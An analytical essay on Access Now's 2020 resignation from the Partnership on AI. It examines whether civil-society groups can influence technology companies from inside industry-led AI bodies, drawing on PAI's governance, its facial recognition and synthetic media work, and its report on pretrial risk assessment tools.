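# Whether civil society should join industry-led AI bodies: Access Now's 2020 exit from the Partnership on AI

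## Why Access Now joined the Partnership on AI and why it left

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a US nonprofit in which technology companies, universities, media organisations and civil-society groups jointly write guidance on the responsible use of artificial intelligence. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined in May 2019 and resigned in October 2020. Access Now said it had not seen PAI change the attitude of its member companies, and that PAI could not support the bans on surveillance technology that Access Now wanted. Rights groups, charities and campaigns face a similar choice whenever an industry sets up a forum and invites them to join. They have to judge whether they can influence the companies from inside or will mostly lend them credibility, and whether leaving would achieve more.

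### A forum founded by companies

Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) in New York on 28 September 2016. According to Google DeepMind (2016), they hoped to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices on its hardest ethical questions. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds Apple to the founding companies and lists four goals: sharing best practices, informing the public, providing an open platform for discussion, and encouraging socially beneficial uses of AI. PAI also says there that it is not a lobbying organisation, though it wants to be useful to policymakers. Company dues fund part of its work. Nonprofit representatives joined its board in 2017.

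Companies were a minority of the Partnership on AI's members by the end of 2020. In its annual report for that year, the Partnership counted 98 partners: 52 nonprofits, 26 academic institutions, 17 companies and three media organisations. They included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the free-expression group Article 19.

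PAI's guidance does not bind its partners. According to Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, PAI develops recommendations with its partners and other experts, and partners may adopt them or test them in a pilot, where the participating organisation decides which of its systems to improve. Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes the next step as to "drive adoption in practice". PAI mentions no penalty for a partner that ignores the advice. Members do share a list of tenets, which Lyons (2018), as PAI's founding executive director, presented to a congressional subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*. One tenet commits members to opposing AI technologies that would violate human rights, which, as written, is close to what Access Now would later ask for.

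### What Access Now hoped for

Access Now gives technical support to people whose digital rights are under threat, makes small grants, lobbies governments and runs RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. Its approach to AI was well established before it became involved with PAI. In May 2018, Access Now and Amnesty International launched the Toronto Declaration, a statement on discrimination by machine learning systems that starts from the rights to equality and non-discrimination (Access Now, 2018). In April 2019, Access Now and two consumer organisations, ANEC and BEUC, supported the AI ethics guidelines of a European Union expert group but stressed that such guidelines could only be a first step. Fanny Hidvegi, a member of Access Now's staff, sat on that expert group.

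Access Now had the same reservation when it joined PAI. In its joining statement, *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it warned that ethics as a policy tool "is not sufficient", and that governments would have to enforce existing safeguards and write new, binding ones. It still looked forward to working with companies and researchers on evidence-based policies, and to helping "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It thought that civil-society members could make the results more grounded and impartial. But it was hoping for enforcement of some kind, which PAI had no evident means to provide.

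The Partnership on AI announced Access Now's admission on 15 May 2019 in *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019), almost seventeen months before Access Now left. Access Now rounds this down when it refers to "the last year" as a member, and VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) likewise says the group joined about a year before it resigned. The difference is minor, but it means Access Now had somewhat longer to form its view.

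Eight other organisations joined on the same day, and they show how varied PAI's nonprofit half was. They included the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which supplies statistics to human rights investigations; BSR, a consultancy network with more than 250 member companies; and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes policies to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation. The number of nonprofit partners therefore overstates how many were likely allies for a group such as Access Now.

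### The letter of 13 October 2020

Access Now published its resignation letter on 13 October 2020. The letter is short and courteous, and it gives five reasons.

Access Now's first complaint was that it saw "an increasingly smaller role" for civil society within PAI. Yet nonprofits' share of the membership grew. Excluding media outlets, the partner list in Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) has 48 nonprofits and 22 companies, and a year later there were 52 and 17. But a group can remain a member and still lose influence if others choose the topics or if it cannot spare the staff to attend. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that taking part in a body like PAI was often unpaid work, that this was a particular difficulty for civil-society organisations, and that PAI was developing a full programme of support for them. PAI's annual reports for 2019 and 2020 describe fellowships, workshops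 and partner meetings, but no programme of that kind. This is consistent with Access Now's complaint but does not show that civil society's role shrank between 2019 and 2020.

Access Now's next reason for leaving was that it did not find that PAI had changed the attitude of member companies or encouraged them to consult civil society "on a systematic basis". It had joined in the hope of making "an impact on corporate behavior". Access Now was better placed to judge whether companies were consulting civil society than whether their attitudes had changed. A company might revise an internal procedure because of something its engineers heard at a PAI workshop, and no outside group would learn of it. But if Amazon or Facebook had begun to consult rights groups systematically, an international digital rights organisation with a seat in the same body would probably have noticed.

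Access Now then wrote that PAI's members held "radically differing views", and that the lack of consensus had led to outputs that were not useful for its own priorities. Its complaint was that the papers did not help an organisation with strong positions of its own, not that they were bad or useless to other people.

Those positions are the fourth reason. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments, which examine what a system does to the rights that international law protects, and red lines, meaning uses that the law should prohibit outright. It set these against three other ways of governing AI:

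- an ethics approach, in which developers commit themselves to principles;
- a risk-based approach, in which the safeguards grow with the estimated danger;
- sandboxing, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's eye, often with some rules relaxed.

Access Now's main example of a red line was facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. PAI took a different approach in its best-known policy paper of 2019, which covered the software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The paper found the tools immature and called for them to meet baseline requirements before courts went on using them. Courts could then keep a tool that met the requirements, whereas a red line would rule out all such tools, however well they performed.

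Access Now's last reason for leaving was that it wanted to work where it could have the most effect. It wrote that the pandemic and the protests over racial justice had made the matter more urgent, and that more governments were now open to banning facial recognition.

### Poor performance or incompatible aims

Access Now claimed that civil society's role was shrinking and that PAI had not swayed companies. Both claims are about how well PAI worked, so better evidence could refute them, and a better-run PAI could have fixed the problems. The claim about red lines is different because it could be true even if every company in PAI listened attentively. Access Now wrote that PAI's outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" its positions. VentureBeat pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. As long as PAI sought consensus among its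 members, it was unlikely to call for a ban on a product that two of its founders sold. The complaint about outputs is partly about how well PAI worked, but the papers disappointed Access Now largely because the members wanted different things.

Even so, "cannot" may be too strong. The tenets already commit members to opposing AI that violates human rights, so the disagreement was over whether facial recognition belongs in that category, and whether PAI should be the one to say so. PAI had also opposed a particular use of AI before. In an April 2020 paper, it argued that the US government should not use PATTERN, a score that predicts whether a federal prisoner will be rearrested, to decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic. However, PAI was criticising a government's decision in that case, and the founding companies had nothing obvious to lose.

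Membership also didn't oblige anyone to keep quiet. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the EFF all led or supported campaigns for bans on facial recognition while they belonged to PAI, and Access Now could presumably have done the same. The incompatibility was therefore mostly a matter of time, because working on papers that would never call for a ban left fewer hours for working on the governments that might impose one.

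Much of this was foreseeable in May 2019. PAI had said that it wrote best practices and did not lobby, and Access Now had said that best practices were not enough. By October 2020, according to Access Now, it had gained experience inside PAI and bans had become a realistic prospect.

Access Now's two complaints are not equally relevant to groups that might treat its resignation as a precedent. A group that wants technology companies to document their systems better, or to label manipulated video clearly, can accept everything Access Now wrote about red lines and still have good reason to join PAI. It would have to take more seriously the charge that companies do not respond to civil society, because that would be a problem for every civil-society member, whatever it is asking for.

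The letter contains little evidence for that charge. Access Now gave no example of a meeting, a draft or a request that went unanswered, and it named no company. It did not urge other groups to leave. It thanked PAI for "a good learning experience" and said that it had learned from conversations with its peers, which is a little hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's description of a resignation "in protest". Access Now also did not claim that its membership had given the companies undeserved credibility, an objection that critics of such bodies often raise.

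### Terah Lyons's reply

Lyons responded for PAI in comments to VentureBeat. She said that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, and that she hoped this would produce results over the following year. Consensus among such different organisations, she said, was hard to reach and could not be rushed. She described PAI as "a pretty young nonprofit" with only two years of programme work behind it, and said it would need more time to "really meaningfully move the needle" on industry practice. But she said it had laid the groundwork and was starting to see results in "some of the incremental choices that our corporate members have made".

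She gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft, among other companies, taking part in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises manipulated video. She also thought PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled these issues internally, though she declined to name some of the companies involved. On facial recognition, she said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact and would not always be best placed to take a stance. She added that it could still help keep the debate well informed and put its members in direct conversation.

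Her point about PAI's age holds up reasonably well. She told Congress in April 2018 that PAI's first three working groups already existed, with more than 120 people from member organisations taking part, so the oldest programmes had been running for at least two and a half years when Access Now left. Two more groups, one of them covering AI and the media, started later in 2018, according to Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice*. "Two years" is therefore a fair average, if slightly generous to PAI. Whether that is too short to expect results is a matter of judgement and depends on the result. Two years should be enough to get a large company to consult rights groups on a regular schedule, though changing how it designs its products may well take longer.

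The incremental choices are harder to assess. Companies took part in the deepfake challenge, but entering or supporting a research competition is not the same as changing a product or a policy. The claim about fairness and transparency cannot be tested without the names. PAI could have supplied better evidence four months later in its annual report for 2020, which has an entry headed "impact" for each programme. The entries list a citation in recommendations to Congress, an online meeting of 23 thinkers, a set of 12 principles for labelling manipulated media, several papers, a conference workshop and a new benchmark. None of them identifies a member company that changed what it did. Some companies may have changed anyway, and the year that Lyons had asked for was not yet over. But PAI's published record contained little evidence against Access Now's statement that it had seen no change.

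In the remarks that VentureBeat printed, Lyons did not address one of the complaints, that civil society's role inside PAI had become smaller.

### After the exit

Neither organisation appears to have discussed the resignation in public again. PAI's annual report for 2020 does not mention it, and Access Now is missing from the report's list of partners. Amnesty International and the international union federation UNI Global Union, both on the previous year's list, are missing too, and PAI gave no reason in either case. Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020), dated 16 December, announced that Lyons would step down at the end of January 2021. The timing alone is not evidence that her departure was connected to Access Now's.

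Access Now has since worked much as it said it would in the letter. After Google revised the ethical guidelines that had kept its AI out of surveillance and weapons, Access Now's *AI Action Summit* (February 2025) treated the change as proof that accountability frameworks were urgently needed. In July 2026 the organisation spoke in a session on human rights at the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva (Access Now, *Oral Statement*, 2026). The Partnership on AI, which is marking its tenth anniversary this year, maintains that building AI responsibly is possible "only when we act in partnership".

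## How much members can influence companies from inside

A civil-society member that wants to change a company through PAI needs PAI to take up its issue and write its view into a recommendation. Someone at the company then has to act on that recommendation. PAI's rules protect nonprofits reasonably well during drafting but give nobody much power over what companies do afterwards.

### The board and the money

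According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. The original board had six nonprofit directors, one director each from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and one shared by Google and DeepMind. The directors approve PAI's overall research strategy and every application for membership. They do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects, so they cannot dictate a project's recommendations, even when those recommendations go against the founding companies' profits. The companies' main contributions pay for PAI's general running costs, and the companies cannot earmark them for particular projects.

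These rules prevent the crudest interference. A director from Amazon has no say over a paper about a product Amazon sells, and Microsoft cannot pay for a study in exchange for a favorable finding. Neither the companies nor the nonprofits can outvote the other on the board, so a plan to expel partners that ignored PAI's advice, for example, would probably need the support of at least one company's director. PAI drew its first nonprofit directors from universities and philanthropic institutions as well as civil society, so the rules do not guarantee rights groups any particular number of seats.

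The protection is weaker on strategy, where the board does have authority. If PAI never takes up a subject, nobody needs to interfere with a paper on it. In October 2020 Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies and had formed no steering committee on it. A week earlier, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies, and all four had seats on PAI's board. There is no evidence that the directors kept the subject off the agenda, though outsiders could not have told if they had. PAI did have an initiative on sharing the wealth from AI more equally.

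PAI depends on its founders less than it used to. It was first funded by multi-year grants from the big technology companies. PAI reported that 53% of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. In 2026 it replaced its chair, Apple's director of AI research, with the BBC's director of research and development. One new vice-chair works for the bank Capital One and the other founded the AI Equity Lab, so none of the three comes from a founding company.

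Still, a company can withdraw its money even if it cannot earmark it. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows revenue of $9.0 million, after a year in which PAI spent about $1.5 million more than it took in. With finances like these, PAI would notice if a large donor stopped paying, and its staff presumably know that without being told. Nonprofit members pay no dues, so they cannot threaten to stop paying.

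### Facial recognition

PAI held a series of workshops on facial recognition between September 2019 and January 2020, while Access Now was a member. They led to *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems*, a short explanatory paper that PAI published on 19 February 2020. PAI distinguished verification, which compares a face with one stored identity, from identification, which looks for a match among many. Both kinds of system turn each face into a list of numbers and score how similar two lists are. People choose the score above which the system reports a match, and lowering this threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer genuine ones. PAI warned that the score does not measure certainty, and that the same score may mean different things in Microsoft's and Amazon's systems. The paper included questions for policymakers to ask, but PAI placed recommendations on the use of the technology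 "out of the scope" of the paper.

Partnership on AI's press release *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) includes praise from two rights groups for PAI's work on facial recognition. Access Now welcomed PAI's efforts to clarify definitions and dispel misconceptions, and repeated its call for red lines. It resigned from PAI less than eight months later. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International called a shared language a vital first step towards regulation, and said PAI's meetings had been "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis of this technology".

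Press releases are usually polite, but Bacciarelli's remark is fairly specific and is good evidence that membership can be useful. A group that campaigns against a technology benefits from hearing the people who build it explain how it works. However, the benefit she described was to Amnesty, and neither group said that a company had learned anything from the workshops or planned to do anything differently.

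Clear definitions can also help people who want a ban. PAI pointed to San Francisco, which had to amend its ban on facial recognition after accidentally outlawing the iPhones it had issued to city employees. But PAI's definition left out software that guesses a person's gender, race or emotional state from a face, because such software is not meant to identify the person. A law that banned "facial recognition" as PAI defined it would leave that software legal unless the drafters named it separately.

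PAI took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition, at a time when some members sold it and others campaigned to prohibit it. In a footnote to the paper, PAI used wording that both sides could accept, writing that people were calling on policymakers to determine "whether and how" the technology could benefit people without violating their rights. As examples it cited Microsoft, Google, IBM and Amazon, which wanted regulation or were working on it, and a coalition letter from the ACLU, which wanted a federal moratorium.

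Vendors and campaigners could agree on definitions because both would rather have the paper than no paper. A vendor loses nothing when a policymaker learns what a match threshold is, and it may be spared a badly drafted law. A campaigner can write a better ban. They could not agree on a call for a ban, because the vendors would prefer PAI to publish nothing. A compromise could easily fail as well. If PAI had recommended that the police use facial recognition only with a warrant and a high match threshold, the vendors might have agreed, but Access Now would have belonged to a body that approved, with safeguards, of something it wanted to outlaw. For a group seeking a prohibition, silence can be better than a moderate recommendation, so the members who were furthest apart both had reason to prefer that PAI say nothing.

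PAI's rules did not require it to wait for its members to agree. It stated in the paper that it "makes independent determinations" and that the text did not represent the views of any specific member. It could have taken a position over some members' objections, and it had taken one on the use of algorithms to assess risk before trial. Lyons's reason for not doing so here was that PAI was not always the body best placed to take a stance. This has some merit, because a call for a ban might have achieved little if Amazon and Microsoft had disowned it the same day. But if PAI generally reasons this way, it will tend to stay silent on the questions that most divide its members, which are often the ones campaigning groups join to raise.

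PAI's staff write its policy papers, and PAI rarely discloses which members contributed, according to VentureBeat. This and the disclaimer about members' views let a company take part in a project without committing itself to anything, so a rights group has no published promise to point to afterwards.

In June 2020, during mass protests in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced temporary moratoriums on selling facial recognition to American police forces, though apparently not because of PAI. PAI's workshops may have influenced someone at either company, but Lyons did not mention the moratoriums among the examples of PAI's influence that VentureBeat printed.

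### Two projects on deepfakes

PAI ought to do better where its members want roughly the same thing. Synthetic media (images, video and audio generated or altered with AI) is probably the best candidate. Technology companies, broadcasters and human rights groups all have reasons to worry about deceptive fakes, and PAI has worked on the problem since 2018.

Its first large project was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the Facebook competition that Lyons cited in PAI's defence. PAI oversaw the competition's governance, which gave outsiders a part in a Facebook project. Leibowicz (2025) later interviewed some of the participants for *Regulating Reality*. One from a media organisation had concluded that it would be "unethical to deploy deepfake detectors", apparently because determined people can learn to evade them. One from civil society was surprised by how little detection had improved since.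 The companies may have learned these lessons too, but Leibowicz does not identify a product or policy that Facebook changed because of the challenge.

The second project has a stronger claim to influence. In February 2023 PAI launched the Synthetic Media Framework, a set of recommendations on consent, disclosure and transparency for organisations that build the tools, create the media or distribute it. According to *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, more than 100 stakeholders gave feedback on it. The wording leaves companies a lot of discretion. For instance, builders should "make best efforts" to embed hidden signals in what their tools produce, and platforms should use "reasonable" methods to find harmful material. PAI compares the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and says it will not audit or certify anyone.

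Organisations that formally support the Framework agree to take part in PAI's community of practice and to write case studies of how they have applied the recommendations. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), who both worked for PAI, agreed with critics that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to stave off regulation. They wrote that PAI required the case studies because it could enforce reporting, though it could not force anyone to follow the guidelines, and because the reports would help civil society hold the institutions to account.

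PAI partly enforced its requirement for case studies. All eighteen organisations that signed up had submitted one by the time of PAI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*. Eleven are companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Two are broadcasters, and five are nonprofit or academic groups such as WITNESS, which works on video and human rights. The original terms asked for a case study every year, but PAI published one from each supporter, in three rounds, and then began to wind up the collection in its existing form. Leibowicz and Cardona mention the "enormous effort and time" that the first round took.

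### What the participants thought

The most detailed testimony about these projects comes from Leibowicz's hour-long interviews with 23 people. Thirteen belonged to organisations that had taken part in the deepfake challenge or the Framework: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe who had taken part in neither.

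A civil-society participant said that PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but that there was "just enough distance" and PAI understood it would lose its identity if it did too much of industry's work. This fits the funding figures quite well. Leibowicz takes it to mean that PAI's independence helps its recommendations have an impact, but the remark only supports the claim that PAI is independent.

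Many of those interviewed thought that progress depended on trust between individuals, which took time to build. One civil-society participant valued conversations that started early and continued, because people then felt able to "stretch their institutional perspective". If PAI changes companies at all, it is probably because an engineer or policy manager hears an argument often enough to take it seriously and then makes it to colleagues. Some interviewees suggested that voluntary guidance could embolden people to press for better practices at their own institutions. Such influence is slow, and outsiders would hardly ever see it. Leibowicz found that these early conversations had become harder to hold as policymaking on synthetic media sped up.

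The interviewees were harsher about voluntary commitments. Someone from industry who had worked on them called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind, let alone collective action". One policymaker called them "all bogus". Others saw them as a first step that lawmakers could build on, and a policymaker who had taken no part in PAI's projects said it was important for civil society to help set the rules. This suggests that members could influence companies indirectly, through PAI and then a government. That may suit a small group without contacts in government. Access Now already lobbied governments itself, so it had less need of PAI for this.

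Leibowicz has worked at PAI since it began, led both projects and knew several of the interviewees professionally. The paper discloses all of this and says that PAI had no editorial control over it. The selection of participants is a bigger problem. Everyone interviewed about the projects came from an organisation that had chosen to take part, and several people declined because of employer constraints. Access Now took part in neither project, so the study could not include a participant who had given up on PAI. It also included only three people from civil society, too few to show what such members generally think. For these reasons, the critical remarks are more persuasive than the favourable ones, particularly the one from industry, since neither the interviewer nor the speaker had an obvious interest in belittling voluntary work.

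### What changed at the companies

The case studies are the best place to look for specific changes, because they gave companies an opportunity to describe them. Several do, but connecting those changes to PAI is difficult.

The clearest example is Meta, which began labelling synthetic content "Made with AI" in May 2024. Creators were surprised to find the label on images with only minor AI edits, so Meta changed it to "AI info". This was a real change to a product with a very large number of users, but Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* attributes it to user feedback and does not mention any advice from PAI or a civil-society member. Google likewise based its labels for YouTube, Search and advertisements on its own research with users. PAI describes Google's recommendations as consistent with the Framework, but that does not show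 that the Framework influenced them. PAI had based the Framework on "existing norms and practices" and consulted industry while writing it, so many companies would have matched it without changing anything.

PAI's summary of OpenAI's case study is more favorable to the Framework than OpenAI's own text. In *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL-E image*, PAI wrote that the Framework had given OpenAI guidance on how to disclose responsibly that DALL·E, its image generator, had made a picture. OpenAI had decided to build a classifier, a program that estimates whether an image came from DALL·E. In early internal tests, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time on unaltered images and more than 95% of the time after common edits such as cropping. But OpenAI (2024) wrote that the Framework "did not provide any guidance" when it was deciding who should have access to the classifier.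 It called PAI's practices for builders "broadly instructive" but complained that they ignored trade-offs, such as whether to put accuracy ahead of openness.

OpenAI also cited the voluntary commitments that it and other AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023, and one of its stated goals was to match or exceed what the rest of the industry had promised. PAI may still have influenced OpenAI, which says it began to discuss the subject seriously in early 2023, when the Framework came out. In 2024 OpenAI also adopted C2PA, a technical standard for recording a file's origin, which the Framework gives as an example of good practice. OpenAI had earlier pointed out that anyone could strip such records from an image by taking a screenshot. PAI could have contributed to this change in policy, but so could the White House, or Adobe and Microsoft, which had helped to start the work behind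 the standard.

PAI's best claim to influence is with TikTok, which introduced a switch that lets users declare that they made a post with AI, and asked them to use it. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* says that the Framework gave TikTok a set of references on harmful uses, and that TikTok responded to the advice on disclosure. TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* also refers to "how we applied the Framework to our own AIGC [AI-generated content] policies". Here a named company links a particular policy to PAI's work, which is more than Lyons could offer in 2020, and PAI probably deserves some credit for the policy's content. It is harder to say whether TikTok would have introduced the switch anyway, because platforms had been writing rules on labelling manipulated media since about 2019, and neither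 statement identifies a decision that TikTok would otherwise have made differently.

The way PAI collected the cases was unlikely to produce better evidence. In the first round, each organisation picked its own subject and chose how much detail to give, although Leibowicz and Cardona say PAI pushed hard for more. According to Partnership on AI's *Our Resources*, PAI narrowed the next five cases to direct disclosure, meaning labels and other signals that audiences can see. But the form OpenAI filled in did not ask it to compare its practice before and after it signed up. The reports still have some value to outsiders. OpenAI explained, for example, why it had withdrawn an earlier tool for detecting AI-written text, and said it would probably limit the new classifier to trusted testers. A rights group inside or outside PAI could use that information to press for wider access.

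A civil-society member's influence is easier to trace in PAI's own text. In its case study, WITNESS proposed amending the Framework to cover seeking consent when synthetic media uses a real person's likeness. Leibowicz and Cardona then listed more detailed advice on consent among their points for future versions. Companies that support the Framework would still be free to decide how to respond to that advice.

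## Whether membership legitimizes industry

A rights group that joins an industry-led body may improve a company's reputation without ever changing its behaviour. Opponents of such bodies call this legitimation, meaning that the company, or the policy it prefers, gains credibility because respected critics belong to the same organisation. If this argument is right, joining can do harm even when the group learns a lot from the meetings.

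The argument depends on a chain of events:

1. Respected critics join the body.
2. The body cites their presence when it publishes its work.
3. Journalists, officials and the public take that work as balanced.
4. They then press less for binding law, or accept a weaker one.

Membership lists and press releases show who joined a body and how it presents its members, but it is harder to find out whether this persuades anyone. Press coverage helps, but ideally a researcher would show people the same recommendations with and without the rights groups' names attached. Showing that pressure for law fell would require estimating what legislators would have done if the critics had stayed away. The argument also depends on the body's output being more favorable to industry than what the critics would produce on their own. If companies accept tough recommendations that their critics helped to write,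 they deserve some of the extra credibility.

Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues more generally that the vagueness of "tech ethics" lets companies use its language to "defuse criticism and resist government regulation" without committing to ethical behaviour. He lists PAI among the coalitions that the industry formed. But companies can talk about ethics without critics joining their coalitions, so the claim that membership legitimizes industry needs separate evidence. A dispute inside PAI over a Californian bail law provides some.

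### The bail law dispute

Rodrigo Ochigame worked for 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, a PAI member, and described the dispute in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). California had recently passed Senate Bill 10, which abolished cash bail and required counties to use pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools compare a defendant's record with other people's to estimate whether the defendant will miss a court date or be rearrested before trial. The Judicial Council of California (2018), which makes rules for the state's courts, invited comments by 14 December 2018 on how judges should use these estimates.

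In November PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the council. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame found this hard to reconcile with PAI's claim that it did not lobby.

Ochigame and three colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools altogether, and they thought PAI's draft treated the use of algorithms to jail people as a technical problem that better data could solve. One colleague warned of "the risk of legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". Another wrote that PAI's association with the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", and that no nonprofit had any power in PAI. The claim about power is overstated, since nonprofits held half the seats on PAI's board, although the board did not decide what such statements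 said.

By Ochigame's account, PAI's staff responded with one "meek concession", a note in the final version that many experts thought it was unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. The researchers urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave PAI. Ochigame argued that academic and nonprofit members should quit, "make a public statement, and form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested giving the money the lab spent on PAI to organisations doing more substantial work on the issue.

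Ito agreed with much of this, but the lab stayed in PAI. He complained to a hedge fund executive that PAI's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that did not seem to work. Ochigame also describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, PAI's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort.

The article is a hostile account by one participant, Ochigame, who left the lab in August 2019, immediately after Ito apologised for his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame had also volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison-abolition group that campaigned against the tools. Neither Ito nor Suleyman responded to requests for comment. The emails are the best evidence in the article because the researchers wrote them at the time. They show that people inside a member organisation feared legitimising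 the industry, but they don't show that PAI's statement persuaded anyone outside.

### PAI's report on risk assessment tools

PAI published its conclusions on 26 April 2019 in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The "final version" that Ochigame quotes appears to be the press release for this report, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), which contains the concession and the same list of topics almost word for word. Between the two passages, PAI advised policymakers either to keep the tools out of decisions to jail people or to resolve the problems behind its requirements. Ochigame does not mention this recommendation. The article also does not quote the December draft directly, so PAI may have changed more than one sentence in response to its critics.

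The report sets out ten requirements, and PAI did not believe any existing tool would meet properly set standards on all of them. Some would be very hard to satisfy. For example, a tool should predict whether someone will commit an offence serious enough to justify detention, but courts mostly have records of arrests. Police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although both groups use it at similar rates. Developers would have to correct for this disparity with a second source of data, such as surveys of crime victims, and then show that the correction worked. PAI knew of no tool built this way. It also wanted governments to reject tools whose makers kept their methods secret, and to give defendants enough information to contest a score.

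PAI told policymakers to compare the tools with other possible reforms where they could, not just with cash bail. In a footnote, it quoted Human Rights Watch's proposal to stop jailing unconvicted people without concrete evidence of a serious and specific threat.

None of this reads like a whitewash, but PAI did leave open whether a better tool might one day be acceptable. Eckersley recalls on his homepage that the group he helped convene at PAI agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts should ever use such systems. Critics at the Media Lab were more certain. In June 2019, Barabas, Benjamin, Bowers and colleagues (2019) told a court commission in Illinois that technical fixes could not solve the tools' problems, and recommended other reforms. Ochigame and Ito were among the 27 researchers who signed their open statement, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave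 Concerns* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). They explained that violence before trial is so rare that a tool mostly raises false alarms. In the data behind one tool, the Public Safety Assessment, 92% of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime.

PAI's report was therefore milder than what some of its members said elsewhere, as the legitimation argument would predict. It is less clear that the companies made it milder. The EFF, a member of PAI, filed its own comments on the Californian rules, which did not need any company's agreement. It asked for audit trails, disclosure of methods, stated levels of confidence and independent validation, much as PAI later did. It also wanted judges to base any decision to detain a medium-risk defendant on factors other than the score.

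Human Rights Watch, another member, took a harder line. It called the tools "inherently flawed" in its *Comments on Proposed California Judicial Council Rules 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), and said in a later letter, *California Judicial Council Pretrial Reform and Operations Workgroup* (2020), that it had "unequivocally opposed any use" of them. The EFF may have concentrated on safeguards because the Judicial Council could not repeal SB 10, though Human Rights Watch opposed the tools and proposed safeguards in the same letter. PAI's rights groups evidently did not all support rejecting the tools outright, and PAI might have struggled to agree on that position even without companies as members.

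Ochigame argues that PAI could be so critical of pretrial risk assessment tools because none of its major member companies sold them. The technology was too controversial and the market too small, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all operated in the much larger market for facial recognition. PAI's later paper on facial recognition fits this explanation, since it made no recommendations on the technology's use. These are only two cases, but a rights group would be sensible to give PAI little credit for independence when it criticises something that none of its main funders sell.

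The explanation also creates a problem for Ochigame, because if the companies had no bail tool sales to lose, sales cannot explain why PAI did not reject the tools outright. Ochigame could answer that companies have a broader interest in treating AI's harms as faults to correct, since this approach protects their other products from bans. This is possible, but none of the emails in the article shows a company pressing for this approach. The disagreement among experts that Eckersley describes is a simpler explanation.

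### How outsiders received the report

PAI did draw attention to its members. It wrote that 30 to 40 partner organisations had contributed suggestions or text to the report. Its press release quoted an analyst at Upturn, a group that had joined civil rights organisations in criticising the Californian rules. PAI warned that the report should not be read as the view of any one member. But it also claimed to report widely held views in "the artificial intelligence research community as a whole", which arguably gave the report more authority than any list of partners.

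Journalists described PAI differently. VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* named Amnesty International, the ACLU, the EFF and Human Rights Watch alongside Amazon, Google and Facebook, and presented the report as an attempt to balance members' opinions. Legal Futures' *AI tools “too biased” for sentencing decisions* called PAI "independent". InsideSources attributed the report to "Big Tech" and listed several company members and a think tank it described as funded by Silicon Valley. The rights groups' membership may have made PAI look more independent to some reporters, but others still saw it as an industry body.

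The reaction of Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment, gives more support to the Media Lab's critics. According to InsideSources, 40 jurisdictions were using the tool. Four days after PAI published its report, Arnold Ventures welcomed it in *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). Arnold Ventures agreed with PAI's principles, called the recommendations "an important step forward", and described validated risk assessments as an approach that aims to reduce racial bias in courtrooms. The statement did not mention that PAI thought no existing tool was good enough, or that PAI had suggested avoiding the tools for decisions to incarcerate.

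PAI had made this easy by offering policymakers a choice. A tool's backer can endorse a list of requirements and promise to work towards them, but it could hardly have welcomed advice to stop. Even so, Arnold Ventures gained credibility from the report without mentioning PAI's civil-society members, and there is no sign that it would have acted differently if the ACLU had not belonged to PAI.

The case provides little evidence about whether such bodies reduce the pressure for binding law. SB 10 required courts to use the tools, so PAI's criticism was an argument against a law that many rights groups also disliked. A pending referendum had already put the law on hold when PAI published its report.

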